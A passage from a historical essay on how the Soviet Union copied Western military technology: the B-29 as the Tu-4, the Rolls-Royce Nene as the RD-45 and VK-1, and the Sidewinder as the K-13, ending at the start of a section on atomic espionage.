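Walter Boyne, a former director of the American National Air and Space Museum, takes the most favourable view of the copy. He argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Tu-4 brought the entire Soviet aircraft industry into the modern age, down to "its most insignificant parts supplier". Hardesty reaches a similar but more cautious judgement in Smithsonian magazine. He thinks Soviet technology remained inferior, but that the project forced the industry to adopt new materials and manufacturing methods it could build on. The later bombers support this view, since they needed suppliers who could make radar, pressurised cabins and complicated electrical systems. According to Duffy and Kandalov, workers in many Soviet industries went on using imperial measurements for more than twenty years, which suggests how deeply the project affected those suppliers.

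Boyne and Hardesty also believe that the project gave the Soviet Union a new way of managing large programmes. Hardesty says that Sergei Korolev, who led the Soviet rocket and space programme, later used Tupolev's system, in which one official was accountable for each ministry. This is plausible, but neither shows how the method passed from Tupolev to Korolev. Beria was overseeing the atomic bomb project in the same years, and Korolev could have learned similar lessons from it.

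The most immediate military gain was the ability to deliver an atomic bomb. The Soviet Union had exploded its first one on a tower in August 1949. On 18 October 1951, a Tu-4 dropped one near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Engineers had adapted some Tu-4s to carry the bomb by adding a heated bomb bay, a new mechanism to hold it, and protection for the crew. Boyne argues that without the Tu-4 the Soviet Union could not have delivered its atomic weapons for many years. The Tu-16 reached the air force in early 1954, so the Soviet Union could deliver a bomb at least two years sooner with the Tu-4, and probably more, because the Tu-16 would have taken longer without it.

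The Tu-4 could not threaten the United States in the way Stalin wanted, because it could reach Chicago or New York only on a one-way flight. Only a few aircraft received equipment for refuelling in the air. The Tu-4 was also a copy of a 1944 bomber, and it did not become fully operational until 1949. Within two years, jet fighters were destroying B-29s over Korea. The Soviet air force began replacing the Tu-4 in 1954.

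The American and Canadian governments still took the bomber seriously. According to Ingenium, they built chains of radar stations and many interceptor bases at enormous cost, partly because they expected better bombers to follow. Soviet planners could hardly have counted on this reaction, but it made a mediocre intercontinental bomber more valuable to them than its range would suggest.

### Whether Samolet 64 could have succeeded

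The main argument against copying the B-29 is that it displaced Tupolev's own bomber, Samolet 64. In September 1943 the government had asked him for a four-engined aircraft in the B-29's class, with pressurised cabins and remotely controlled turrets. FAS gives its planned range as 6,500 kilometres with four tonnes of bombs, further than the Tu-4 could fly with three. When Stalin summoned Tupolev in the early summer of 1945, Tupolev brought an album of colour pictures of the design. According to Weapons and Warfare, Stalin began talking about the B-29 almost at once.

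By then Samolet 64 was in trouble. Military Review's *Bomber "T". Between Pe-8 and Tu-4*, a translated Russian article, reports that the air force inspected a full-size mock-up in September 1944 and asked for many changes, including a radar. It inspected a revised version in February 1945 and asked for more changes. The article concludes that Soviet industry could not then meet these demands, especially for equipment and weapons. Boyne agrees that the bomber was late and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment.

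Tupolev had enough experience with large metal aircraft that he could very probably have built the airframe. But Samolet 64 needed much of the equipment that Soviet factories later struggled to copy, even with American examples to work from. Without it, the bomber would have had a good range in theory, but its crews could not have found a target through cloud or aimed their guns as planned.

A less ambitious option was to modernise the Pe-8, the old Soviet heavy bomber. I. F. Nezval's design bureau in Kazan had designed a thoroughly modernised version with better engines and twice the bomb load. By early 1944 Plant No. 22 had more than 4,000 drawings for it and had made some of the parts and assembly jigs. The government stopped the work that March, four months before the first B-29 landed, and in 1945 it turned down a proposal to revive the project because it had chosen to copy the B-29.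 Military Review argues that the modernised Pe-8 could have served as the main Soviet strategic bomber until 1949. It would have been much less risky than Samolet 64 or the Tu-4. But Nezval himself did not think it could meet the country's postwar needs, because a really new bomber required new equipment and weapons.

A better alternative might have been to copy the American equipment and put it in Tupolev's own airframe, Samolet 64. The equipment delayed the Tu-4 longer than the airframe did, so Tupolev might have had time to finish his own. The Soviet Union would then have gained most of the same industrial experience and perhaps a bomber with a longer range. But the air force had asked for changes to Samolet 64 at both inspections, and it might well have kept asking while suppliers were still learning to make the parts. Without a finished bomber to copy, Stalin could not have forbidden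 changes as he did with the Tu-4.

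## Copied jet engines and the alloys they needed

Tupolev did not have to copy the B-29's engine because he could use one designed by Shvetsov. In 1946, Soviet fighter designers had no Soviet jet engine they could use instead of a copy. Their factories were making copies of two German engines, the Jumo 004 and the BMW 003, which produced 800 to 900 kilograms of thrust. The British Rolls-Royce Nene produced more than 2,000. Britain sold the Soviet Union 25 Nenes, and Soviet factories soon had a close copy in production. The turbine blades were the hardest parts to reproduce.

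### Why a turbine blade is hard to copy

A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it, and lets the hot gas escape backwards through a nozzle. On its way out, the gas turns a turbine, a wheel with blades around its rim, which drives the compressor. The turbine blades are the hottest moving parts of the engine, and in the Nene they spun at up to 12,300 revolutions a minute. At that speed, a 100-gram blade 25 centimetres from the centre of the shaft pulls outward with about 42,000 times its own weight, which puts a load of more than four tonnes on its root.

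The blades of the Jumo 004 worked at over 700°C under a pull of more than 2.5 tonnes per square centimetre, according to *Климов* (Сухановский, 2012), a biography of the designer who led the copying. Good steel can hold that load indefinitely when it is cold, but at 700°C it slowly stretches, which engineers call creep. A blade that stretches too far will break or hit the casing, which has to sit close to the blades because gas that leaks past them does no work. Mechanics had to replace the engine before either happened.

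In 1941, British metallurgists developed Nimonic 80, an alloy for jet engines. It was mostly nickel, with about 20% chromium to protect it from the hot gas and small amounts of titanium and aluminium. These two metals combine with some of the nickel to form tiny hard particles that obstruct creep, the slow stretching of hot metal under load. To form the particles, the maker heats the alloy to more than 1,000°C so that the titanium and aluminium dissolve evenly, cools it, and then holds it at around 700°C for many hours. If the second heating is too hot or too long, the particles grow large and far apart, and the blade stretches sooner.

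Chemical analysis shows how much titanium a blade contains, but not how the maker heated it. The particles that formed during heating were too small to see in an ordinary microscope. The blade's life also depends on how the maker melted the metal, which affects its impurities, and forged it, which affects the size of its crystals. The copier has to guess at all of this, and each guess takes a long time to check. To be sure that a blade will last 100 hours, engineers have to keep a sample hot and under load for about that long.

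Stepan Mikoyan, a test pilot and nephew of the fighter designer Artem Mikoyan, trained at a Soviet factory that was copying the Nene. He recalled that the blade alloy was the hardest thing to reproduce. People there told him that Rolls-Royce kept its alloy and blade workshops secret, whereas Soviet engine factories kept the assembly shop secret.

### The sale of the Nene and the Derwent

In the spring of 1946 Moscow asked to buy some Nenes and some Derwents, a smaller Rolls-Royce engine, along with the right to manufacture them. Air & Space's *The Comet Affair* reports that Moscow threatened that if Britain refused, relations would get worse and Britain would not be able to buy Soviet timber, which it badly needed.

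The British government classed the manufacturing rights as secret that July and refused to sell them. A. R. W. Low, a junior minister at the Ministry of Supply, told Parliament that the government had also withheld an export licence for the engines for several months (Hansard, 1953). Stafford Cripps, the minister responsible for trade, wanted the sale because Britain was short of money and led the world in jet engines. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, warned that the Soviets might be producing copies within three to five years, and exclaimed at one meeting, "How mad we are!" The Air Ministry was less worried because Rolls-Royce was confident of staying several steps ahead of any customer.

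Prime Minister Clement Attlee approved the sale of engines in September 1946 but would not sell complete jet aircraft. He thought that refusing the engines would only cause suspicion. George Strauss, the Minister of Supply, later told Parliament that Rolls-Royce had received permission to sell ten Nenes in September 1946 and another 15 in March 1947 (Hansard, 1948). The government banned further exports in March 1948.

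Strauss gave the total as 25 Nenes and 30 Derwents in Hansard (1951). The magazine Flight International printed 35 Nenes in its report of Low's speech, but Hansard has 25 for the same speech, so 35 is probably a misprint. Some later accounts give 40, perhaps by counting the second batch of 15 twice.

Accounts of the terms also differ. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Jet That Shocked the West* claims that Attlee offered a production licence in return for a promise of non-military use. Low said the government had refused to sell the manufacturing rights. He had little reason to protect Attlee, since he spent much of the speech attacking him for the sale. Strauss mentioned only a commercial contract and pointed out that the engines were not on the secret list. This meant Rolls-Royce could publish the engines' performance, but the drawings and manufacturing data normally stayed secret.

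The Soviet Union therefore bought the engines without the documents needed to make them. Seventeen Soviet engineers trained at the Rolls-Royce works in Derby in 1947, but they were learning to maintain and repair the engine, not to build it. According to Сухановский, the Soviet delegation had wanted only three engines and a licence, but the British insisted on selling far more. The extra engines helped the copiers, who used up six Nenes in measurements, analysis and long tests.

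### The story of the metal shavings

In a popular story, Soviet visitors to the Rolls-Royce works wore soft-soled shoes to pick up metal shavings from the floor, so that chemists could identify the alloys. Daily Kos' *Icons of Aviation History The MiG 15* tells it as fact. In *Rolls Royce 100 years old today*, a British car forum discussion, one member remembered hearing it on the History Channel. Сухановский recounts a version in which Vladimir Klimov, who led the delegation's engine experts, dropped his handkerchief and picked up shavings with it. Сухановский calls this baseless factory folklore and adds that a British documentary staged a similar scene.

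The story of the stolen shavings is poorly attested. Klimov's old firm approved Сухановский's biography, which counts in the story's favour because the firm would probably not want its founder called a thief, but no eyewitness seems to have described either the shoes or the handkerchief. The shavings would also have been of little use. They could only have shown what the alloy contained, and Soviet chemists could soon learn that by cutting up blades from the 55 complete engines the Soviet Union owned.

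### The RD-500 and the RD-45

Klimov had already put a French piston engine, the Hispano-Suiza, into Soviet production in the 1930s and then developed it into the M-105, which powered most Soviet fighters during the war. He always began by copying exactly. When his designers asked to improve a few things on the Nene, he told them to change nothing until they had more experience.

The first British engines reached Plant No. 45 in Moscow by the end of 1946, and the designers finished their study and drawings in about two months. As with the B-29, they had to convert inches to millimetres. The difficulty was choosing the fits between parts, because a fit that was too loose reduced the engine's performance and one that was too tight made parts fail. The designers relied on their experience with piston engines to choose.

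The Soviet copy of the Derwent was named the RD-500, and the copy of the Nene the RD-45. Soviet metallurgists chose an alloy called KhN 80T to replace Nimonic 80. It had poor resistance to creep but matched the British alloy's other properties at high temperature.

The first RD-500 was being tested by 31 December 1947. Its fuel burned unevenly, which cracked the combustion chambers. Soviet engineers had modified the fuel, speed-control and starting systems, and these changes may have caused the problem. If so, Klimov's rule was a good one. The engineers had fixed the problem by September 1948, when the engine passed a 100-hour acceptance test.

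Engines in service never came close to 100 hours. About 30% of the turbine blades failed inspection because the crystals in the metal had re-formed after casting, and blades that passed could still stretch dangerously in use. The factory also had to adjust up to 40% of the early engines individually before delivery. It could probably pick enough good blades for one test engine but could not make enough for hundreds.

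The factory got much better at building the RD-500, but the engine's blades continued to wear out early. Each engine took 20,000 hours of labour in 1947 and 4,734 by March 1949, close to the target of 4,000. Soviet factories built about 859 in all.

George Wigg, a Labour MP who defended the sale in 1953, argued that the real secret was the "know-how", which the Russians could not get even if they had the engine. The RD-500's blades suggest that he was partly right. But the Soviet air force could use short-lived engines as long as the factories kept replacing them.

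The RD-45 also had trouble with its metal. When Stepan Mikoyan asked Klimov whether the engine differed from the Nene, Klimov joked that it did, because the British nameplate read "Nene" and the Soviet one read "RD-45". The two engines also used different alloys.

### The VK-1

Klimov's bureau started designing a more powerful version of the Nene before it had seen one. In mid-1946 Klimov brought his designers a few journal articles and one photograph of a cross-section of the engine, and they began drawing the VK-1 from these. They revised the design after taking a real Nene apart.

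The VK-1 had larger combustion chambers and a larger turbine than the Nene. Its airflow was 45 kilograms a second, up from 41, and its thrust was 2,700 kilograms, up from about 2,270. Veterans of the bureau recalled that Klimov agreed to the extra air but strictly forbade them to raise the temperature, which would have made the blades creep faster. Stepan Mikoyan remembered instead that good blade material had allowed the gas to be hotter. The figures give his account some support. Thrust rose 19% while airflow rose only 10%, so the gas must have been leaving about 8% faster. The simplest way to achieve that is to make the gas hotter, though a better compressor would also help.

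Even a modest enlargement caused new faults. The exhaust nozzle burned through until the designers shortened it slightly. In the air force's 1949 tests in the MiG-15 fighter, the engine vibrated, and the airflow through the compressor sometimes broke down. Pilots could not use the engine normally above 6,000 metres because its controls did not hold a steady engine speed. The aircraft passed the tests on the fourth attempt, and the government approved it in June 1950.

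The VK-1 had a life of 100 hours when the government ordered production in May 1949, and by 1952 the improved VK-1A had a guaranteed life of 250 hours. Soviet metallurgists were evidently learning to make better blades. One of their later alloys, EI437B, contained a trace of boron, which strengthens the boundaries between the crystals. VIAM, the Soviet institute for aviation materials, says that in the 1960s it developed cast alloys for blades with internal cooling passages, and that these blades could run 200°C hotter than blades of EI437B, which had been the best forged alloy. This is the institute's own account, but it describes original research that went well beyond copying Nimonic.

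In November 1951 Nigel Birch, a British air minister, reported that captured MiG-15 engines were copies of the Nene and that some gave more thrust (Hansard, 1951). General Hoyt Vandenberg of the US Air Force told a secret Senate hearing the same year that the engines were better than any American jet engine. That was probably too generous. Rolls-Royce had also enlarged the Nene to make the Tay, which an American company was building under licence. The VK-1 shows that Klimov's bureau could modify the Nene about as well as Rolls-Royce could.

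### How much of its lead Britain lost

Duncan Sandys, the Minister of Supply, said in 1953 that the sale had cut Britain's lead by about two years (Hansard, 1953). Two months later, Low said the lead had been about five years in 1946 and "three years or less" by 1949.

Neither man explained how he arrived at these figures. Both were Conservatives blaming a Labour government, and Sandys gave his figure as an opinion during an argument with Labour MPs. Low also attributed the whole change to the sale, although Soviet engineers would have learned something in those three years from captured German specialists and from their own work.

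Other politicians made much less believable claims. The Conservative MP Air Commodore Harvey said the sale had saved the Russians ten to twelve years of research, but Britain had needed only about seven years to get from its first experimental jet engine, in 1937, to the Nene. Labour's Arthur Woodburn said government experts thought the Russians could not have learned anything new from the engines, but the captured parts made that very hard to believe.

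A better check on the estimate is what the Soviet air force would have used instead. The most promising Soviet engine was Arkhip Lyulka's TR-1. According to Pioneer in the aviation forum thread *What if the Soviet Union did not recieve RR Derwent & Nene turbojets*, it first ran in August 1946 and gave only 1,350 kilograms of thrust, less than its designers had planned. A more powerful version exploded during testing in 1947. The MiG-19, the next fighter with suitable Soviet-designed engines, did not fly until 1952, whereas MiG-15s with the copied Nene had reached squadrons by October 1949.

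A gain of two years therefore seems about right, and it may be too low for fighters. Without the Nene, the Soviet Union might have developed its own engines faster, which would reduce the gain. Still, the time saved mattered a great deal because it put the MiG-15 over Korea in time to meet the B-29. Bevin had warned that copying would take three to five years, but the copy was in mass production less than three years after the first delivery.

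Low was careful to say that the lead had shrunk "in this type of engine". Britain had meanwhile moved on to another type.

### Klimov's later engines and Lyulka's

The Nene had a centrifugal compressor, a spinning wheel that flings air outward. This design is simple and strong, but it makes the engine wide and is hard to scale up to move much more air. An axial compressor pushes air straight back through many rows of small blades, each row raising the pressure a little. The engine is slimmer and can be scaled up more easily, but the rows have to work together over a wide range of speeds. Designers could not learn how to match the rows by taking apart a Nene, because it had no axial compressor.

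In 1947 Klimov's bureau began designing an axial engine for propeller aircraft, the VK-2. It passed its state tests in 1950 but never went into production because better engines had appeared. The bureau also kept trying to improve its centrifugal engines. In 1952 it began testing the VK-7, which eventually gave 4,200 kilograms of thrust, over 50 percent more than the VK-1, but the fighter built for it was no better than the MiG-19.

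The VK-3 was far more ambitious. The bureau began it in 1949, only two years after copying the Nene. It had ten rows of compressor blades and sent some of the air around the combustion chamber, which no earlier Soviet engine with an afterburner had done. An afterburner burns extra fuel behind the turbine to add thrust. With its afterburner on, the VK-3 produced 8,440 kilograms of thrust, about three times that of the VK-1.

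The ring of fixed blades in front of the VK-3's turbine cracked every time the engine went on the test stand. Klimov asked for alternatives, and two designers produced 17. He chose one, altered it, and had a working version three weeks later. But the engine was still unreliable when it flew in a fighter in 1956. New compressor blades did not fix the problem, and the programme ended in January 1958. Lyulka's less advanced AL-7F replaced the VK-3. The AL-7F also went into another fighter, the La-250, although it gave much less thrust than Klimov's VK-9, because the VK-9 was not ready.

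Lyulka had been working on axial jet engines since before the British sale, and the AL-7 came from his own line of designs, which began with the TR-1. Developing his own designs was also slow, and the AL-7 did not reach production until 1954 or 1955. One member of the forum describes it as notoriously unreliable until a later version, the AL-7F-1. A forum comment is weak evidence, but this one fits the TR-1's history.

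The VK-3 was a harder engine to build than the AL-7, and both were unreliable at first. The main difference is that Lyulka had started designing axial engines at least three years earlier than Klimov and was able to keep improving one until it worked. The comparison therefore doesn't show that copying had left Klimov unable to design. His bureau did learn to produce original engines, and later designed the GTD-350, a gas-turbine engine for helicopters. But his success with the Nene gave him little advantage over Lyulka when both had to design the next type.

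The Nene may have helped other Soviet designers indirectly. The same forum member doubts that the engine influenced the AL-7's design, but thinks Soviet metallurgists may have learned from the Rolls-Royce materials. Klimov's veterans recalled that Soviet engineers made wide use of British test data on blade shapes, but did not explain how the engineers got it. In May 1954, Western spies photographed new Soviet bombers over Moscow. The bombers' axial engines seemed more powerful than the Avon, Rolls-Royce's axial successor to the Nene.

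## What Soviet designers learned from a captured Sidewinder missile

The American AIM-9B Sidewinder, a small heat-seeking missile that fighters fired at other aircraft, was much easier to copy than the Nene. Soviet engineers obtained one in the autumn of 1958, and their version, the K-13, went into production in February 1960. The K-13 was a far smaller job than the Tu-4, but one of the engineers later described the work as an education in missile design.

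### The missile in the MiG-17

In the late summer of 1958 China and Taiwan were fighting over islands in the Taiwan Strait. China's MiG-17 fighters could fly higher and faster than Taiwan's American-built F-86 Sabres, so their pilots could usually choose when to attack. The United States secretly supplied Taiwan with Sidewinders to make up for this. According to the aviation news site Alert 5, a batch arrived on 18 August, and Taiwan's pilots first used the missiles on 24 September, firing six and shooting down four MiG-17s with them. *Freedom's "Flying Snake"* (Young, 2021) dates the first battle with the missiles to 22 September.

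One missile is said to have hit a MiG-17 without exploding and stayed stuck in the aircraft while the pilot flew home. *R-3, R-13M guided missile* (2020) dates this to 24 September, while other accounts give 28 September. Missilery.info, a reference site on missiles, and *History of the Electro-Optical Guided Missiles* (Hpasp, 2016) describe another missile that fell into a muddy rice field. Both say it reached the Soviet Union in early 1958, which cannot be right if Taiwan received its first Sidewinders in August.

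The MiG-17 story is probably true. Russian and Western writers agree on the main point, although some of them may be repeating one another. The story also fits the count for 24 September, when two of the six missiles did not bring down an aircraft. Even if it is wrong, China certainly recovered at least one Sidewinder in good condition. Soviet specialists went to China that November, and the Chinese eventually handed over what they had, though they held back the heat-seeking head for a while.

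Ron Westrum, who wrote a history of the Sidewinder, claims that the Soviet Union got the plans from Stig Wennerström, a Swedish colonel who spied for Moscow, and copied the missile so closely that even the part numbers matched. Wennerström did pass on information about the Sidewinder, which may have helped with details, but the copy can be explained without it. Soviet engineers could have read the part numbers off the captured missile, and they were test-firing the copy by March 1959.

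### How the Sidewinder worked

The US Navy had not asked for a missile like the Sidewinder. Its weapons offices wanted large radar-guided missiles for shooting down bombers, and Young reports that they tried several times to end the project. William McLean, who led the work at the navy's test station at China Lake in California, thought those missiles were too complicated. He decided his would be no bigger than a 5-inch rocket that navy aircraft already carried. It would home on the heat of a jet engine, so the fighter would not need an elaborate radar.

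A curved mirror behind a glass dome in the nose focused infrared radiation onto a small cell of lead sulphide, whose electrical resistance changes when infrared falls on it. The cell could detect a hot engine but could not show where it was, so the designers spun a patterned disc in front of it. In an example Hpasp gives, the disc turns 100 times a second and has stripes on only one half. The signal flickers about 1,000 times a second while the striped half crosses the image of the engine, then stops flickering while the plain half crosses it. The moment in each turn when the flicker starts shows which way the target lies. A cloud covers many stripes at once, so the signal from it hardly changes and the electronics can filter it out.

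The mirror and disc spun together, so they acted as a gyroscope. They kept pointing in the same direction however the missile moved, unless magnetic coils pushed them round to follow the target. The strength of the push needed therefore measured how fast the direction to the target was changing.

Sailors know that another ship is on a collision course if it grows larger but stays in the same direction. The Sidewinder used the same rule. If the direction to the target was changing, the missile turned until that direction held steady, and then flew towards a point ahead of the target. The electronics amplified the signal that moved the mirror and used it to move the fins as well. The missile did not need to measure the target's distance or speed.

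The missile steered with four small fins near the nose. Hot gas from a burning charge pushed on the fins, and the signal from the seeker, the missile's heat-seeking head, controlled how hard it pushed. Most missiles of the time had an autopilot to measure the turn and correct the fins, because a fin at a given angle has a much stronger effect in fast, dense air than in slow, thin air. McLean's team did without one by controlling the force on the fin instead of its angle. If the air pushed twice as hard, the fin settled at half the angle and produced the same turning force.

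The missile also had to be kept from rolling rapidly, which would have disrupted the steering. Each tail fin had a small hinged flap, called a rolleron, containing a notched metal wheel that the airstream spun at 40,000 to 60,000 revolutions a minute. If the missile began to roll, the spinning wheel tipped sideways, as a gyroscope does, and moved the flap to counter the roll without any electronics. According to Hpasp, the whole missile had only 20 moving parts, and its seeker had 14 vacuum tubes, of which only nine operated during flight.

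### The K-13

The Soviet air force had fielded its first air-to-air missile, the K-5, in 1957. It followed a radar beam from the fighter, so the pilot had to keep the beam on the target until the missile hit, whereas a pilot who fired a Sidewinder could turn away at once. Soviet designers had been developing a heat-seeking missile of their own, a version of the K-8, since 1955, but it was far larger than the Sidewinder and meant for heavy interceptors.

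Some officials thought the Sidewinder had done badly over Taiwan and doubted that it was worth copying. Dmitri Ustinov, a deputy head of the Soviet government, blamed the poor results on the Taiwanese pilots' inexperience. If Alert 5's figures are right, both sides were mistaken, because four kills from six missiles was an excellent result. The Soviet air force knew of only five launches and evidently had little idea how they had gone.

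Hpasp dates the order to copy the missile to 28 November 1958. The order went to a design bureau later called Vympel, which had to suspend work on its own K-7 missile. The bureau's head, Ivan Toropov, had earlier copied the B-29's gun-aiming computer.

The seeker was the hardest part to copy. The Americans had packed its electronics into a compartment 45 centimetres long and sealed them in plastic to protect them from the force of the launch. Hpasp reports that the bureau brought in master carvers from Yakutia, in Siberia, to cut the tiny components out intact. Even then, Soviet factories could not reproduce the seeker, so two institutes designed rival versions based on it and the bureau chose one. Soviet industry could not copy the rocket motor either, so the K-13 used a Soviet motor that burned a nitroglycerine propellant.

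The first K-13s appeared in 1960 with the MiG-21 fighter, but their range was shorter than the air force wanted. An improved version, the R-3S, formally entered service in March 1962. The Sidewinder had reached American carriers in July 1956, so the copying lag was four years for the first version and nearly six for the R-3S, which the Soviet Union built in large numbers. The table uses figures from Hpasp and Missilery.info.

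| | AIM-9B | R-3S |
|---|---|---|
| Diameter | 127 mm | 127 mm |
| Total push from the motor | about 38,500 newton-seconds | 38,000–40,000 newton-seconds |
| Time under control | up to 20 seconds | at least 21 seconds |
| Greatest launch range | 1.8 km at sea level, 10.6 km at 15 km altitude | 7.6 km |
| Tightest turn in which a pilot could fire | 2 g | 2 g |

The substitute motor therefore gave about the same total push as the American one. The R-3S also had an 11.3-kilogram warhead, more than twice as heavy as the original's. The two missiles' ranges are hard to compare because range depends so much on altitude. Range mattered little in combat anyway, since pilots in Vietnam fired most R-3S missiles at distances of 1,200 to 2,500 metres.

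The copy had the original's weaknesses too. Both missiles could attack an aircraft only from behind, where the hot metal of its engine was visible. Rain and cloud blocked the heat, and a target could escape by flying towards the sun because the missile would follow the sun instead. Missilery.info reports that in 1966 North Vietnamese pilots shot down 16 American aircraft with 46 R-3S missiles, a success rate of 35%. Hpasp gives the US Air Force's rate with the AIM-9B between 1965 and 1968 as 16%.

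This doesn't show that the copy was better. The North Vietnamese figure may include claims that American records would not confirm. North Vietnamese pilots also preferred to surprise a formation from behind and leave, while American pilots often fired at MiGs that were already turning. Other users of the R-3S did much worse. Egyptian pilots fired 13 to bring down two Israeli Mirages in one battle in 1968, and Indian MiG-21s scored only two of their ten victories with it in 1971.

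### What the engineers learned

According to EurAsian Times, Gennady Sokolovsky, later the chief engineer at Vympel, recalled that the Sidewinder had been "a university offering a course in missile construction technology". He was speaking long afterwards and was generous to the Americans, but he had little reason to exaggerate how much his own bureau had learned from their missile.

The captured Sidewinder showed Toropov's engineers that a simple missile could work. Their bureau's experimental missiles had been larger, more complicated and much less reliable. A designer who doubts that a missile can do without an autopilot will usually add one to be safe. The engineers now had a working missile without one, so they knew it was possible and could concentrate on finding out why it worked.

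They could do this because the Sidewinder was small. An engineer could hold the seeker in his hands, spin the mirror, shine a lamp at it and watch the fins move. He could see that one spinning mirror gathered the heat, held a steady direction and measured the target's movement. He could also see that the missile used airflow for tasks that other designers gave to electronics. He could then apply those ideas to a missile that looked nothing like a Sidewinder. In contrast, no single engineer could have understood every part of a B-29.

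The K-13 also had detachable sections for the seeker, steering, warhead, fuse and motor. This design made the missile easier to manufacture and later let the bureau fit a better seeker without designing a new missile.

However, Soviet designers could not learn the reason for every design choice from the captured missile. The K-13 was exactly 5 inches across, for example, because McLean had started with an existing American rocket. The designers had no such rocket to reuse, but they kept the diameter, presumably because changing it would have meant rearranging everything inside.

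The limits of what the bureau had learned became clearer when it tried to modify the missile. In 1961 it started work on a K-13 that homed on radar reflections instead of heat. The Americans were making a similar Sidewinder and fitted the radar seeker into roughly the same space as the heat-seeking one. The Soviet version was noticeably longer and heavier, and it did not enter service until 1966 or 1967. Other Soviet missiles also grew when designers gave them radar seekers, so the main problem was probably that Soviet electronics were bulkier. Toropov's engineers may have understood how to make a compact missile but lacked small enough parts.

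### More stolen Sidewinders

The Soviet Union kept acquiring Sidewinders. In October 1967 Manfred Ramminger, a West German architect working for Soviet intelligence, and two accomplices stole one from an air base at Neuburg, in Bavaria. They wheeled it out on a handcart, and Ramminger sent it to Moscow by air freight. Soviet engineers also got access to the AIM-9D, a later American version with a cooled seeker, through the Vietnam War. Cooling makes the seeker's heat-sensing cell more sensitive, so it can detect an engine from further away.

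On 28 November 1967 the Soviet government ordered a new version with a cooled seeker, the R-13M. EurAsian Times links the R-13M to Ramminger's missile. He had stolen that missile only about five weeks earlier, which left little time to study it, so the missiles from Vietnam seem a likelier reason for the order. The designers could still have used Ramminger's missile later.

The R-13M entered service in January 1974, more than six years after the order. The original K-13 project had gone from the order to the R-3S in less than three and a half years. The second project was more ambitious. The R-13M had a new fuse, a more powerful warhead and a longer-burning motor, and pilots could fire it in turns of up to 3.7 g. But in 1976 the Americans began producing the AIM-9L, which could attack an aircraft from any direction, including head-on.

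### The R-60 and the R-73

Soviet designers were meanwhile working on a smaller missile, the R-60, that was not a copy. Valka.cz's *R-60* dates the first studies to 1968, at a bureau led by Matus Bisnovat. The missile weighed 44 kilograms, little more than half as much as the R-3S, and entered service in the early 1970s. It was small, light and agile, the qualities that engineers admired in the Sidewinder. Bisnovat may have learned from Toropov's work, since Soviet missile bureaus used some of the same suppliers, but his bureau had been developing the heat-seeking K-8 before anyone in Moscow had seen a Sidewinder.

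The R-73, which entered service in 1984, was much more original. It weighed 105 kilograms and could attack a target from any direction. Vanes deflected the motor's exhaust so that the missile could turn sharply just after launch, when air was moving too slowly over its fins to turn it well. A sight on the pilot's helmet pointed the seeker where he was looking, so he could fire at an aircraft about 45 degrees to one side. A pilot with an R-3S had to point his fighter to within a few degrees of the target.

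The Russian sales catalogue entry *R-73E* describes the export version as "one of the world's first all-aspect short-range missiles", meaning it could attack a target from any direction. The AIM-9L could do this eight years earlier, but it had neither the helmet sight nor the steerable exhaust, and the United States did not field a missile that combined them until the AIM-9X in 2003. After German reunification in 1990, Western pilots flew mock battles against former East German MiG-29s with the R-73 and found themselves at a serious disadvantage at close range.

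Soviet designers were therefore ahead in short-range missiles for most of two decades, although the Americans had thought of the same ideas. In the 1970s the US Navy put helmet sights on some of its Phantom fighters and began developing Agile, a missile with a steerable exhaust, which it later cancelled as too expensive. The United States then spent more on radar-guided missiles that could hit an enemy long before a close fight began.

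Only a small part of the R-73 can have come from the missile captured in 1958. That missile had no helmet sight or steerable exhaust, and its uncooled seeker could not have detected an aircraft from the front. The copy did give Vympel a reliable weapon, factories that could make heat-seeking heads, and an early lesson in keeping missiles simple. Vympel then had 26 years of tests, combat reports and further stolen Sidewinders to learn from. Without the copy, Soviet designers would probably still have produced a good heat-seeking missile by the 1980s, because they had begun one in 1955. That missile might have been larger, and the MiG-21 would have gone without a good missile for several years.

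### China's PL-2

China had the captured missile before the Soviet Union did but produced its own version much later. When it obtained the missile, its factories were only starting to make the K-5 from Soviet documents. An article in China Aviation News (2013) describes how Zhu Chuanqian, a chemist by training, led the K-5 project. Before the Soviet advisers left in the summer of 1960, he copied out much of their data and memorised the formulas he had no time to write down. The first missile still missed its target because of a radar alignment fault that his team could not find at the time.

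Under an agreement of March 1961, the Soviet Union sent China the K-13's documents and several sample missiles in return for the captured Sidewinder. China had full documentation but did not finish testing its version, the PL-2, until 1967, about six years later. Toropov's bureau had gone from the order to mass production in 15 months, working mainly from the missile itself. China's political upheavals account for part of the delay, but Toropov's engineers had also been designing missiles of their own before the Sidewinder arrived. Chinese designers later improved the PL-2 several times.

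## Stolen atomic bomb designs and the industry that had to be built

Soviet engineers copied the American atomic bomb from documents, without a bomb to take apart as they later had with the Sidewinder missile. Spies gave them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb within months of its first test in July 1945, and the Soviet Union exploded a copy on 29 August 1949. It spent much of the time in between finding uranium and building an industry to turn it into plutonium.

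An atomic bomb needs either uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that is very hard to separate from the common form, or plutonium, which a nuclear reactor makes from ordinary uranium. Both start with uranium ore, and the Soviet Union had very little of it in 1945.

### What the spies delivered

Soviet agents passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the bomb. The first reports came from Britain. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) describes a September 1941 message from Donald Maclean, a British diplomat spying for Moscow, reporting that a government committee thought a bomb was possible within two years. Stalin suspected a trick to draw resources away from the war. He approved a small project only in February 1943, with the physicist Igor Kurchatov as scientific director.

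By July 1943 Kurchatov had read 237 reports from the United States. Of these, 55 were about uranium chemistry, 29 were about graphite reactors, and only ten were about a uranium bomb. The early material was therefore mostly about making the bomb's ingredients. Other agents supplied plant designs from the uranium works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and data on a Canadian reactor.

Some of this intelligence saved the Soviet project from specific mistakes. In *Trinity at Dubna*, an account of a reunion of Soviet bomb veterans, Reed and Kramish (1996) report that intelligence sources warned Kurchatov about a by-product that builds up in a running reactor and can shut it down. The Americans had discovered how serious this was only when their first large reactor stopped working.

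The Soviets got the design of the plutonium bomb from two physicists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. Klaus Fuchs was a German communist who became a British subject. He offered his help to the Soviet embassy in London in 1941 and later handed over the design of the bomb he had worked on. Ted Hall, an American, was 19 when he approached the Soviets in 1944.

### Why two sources mattered

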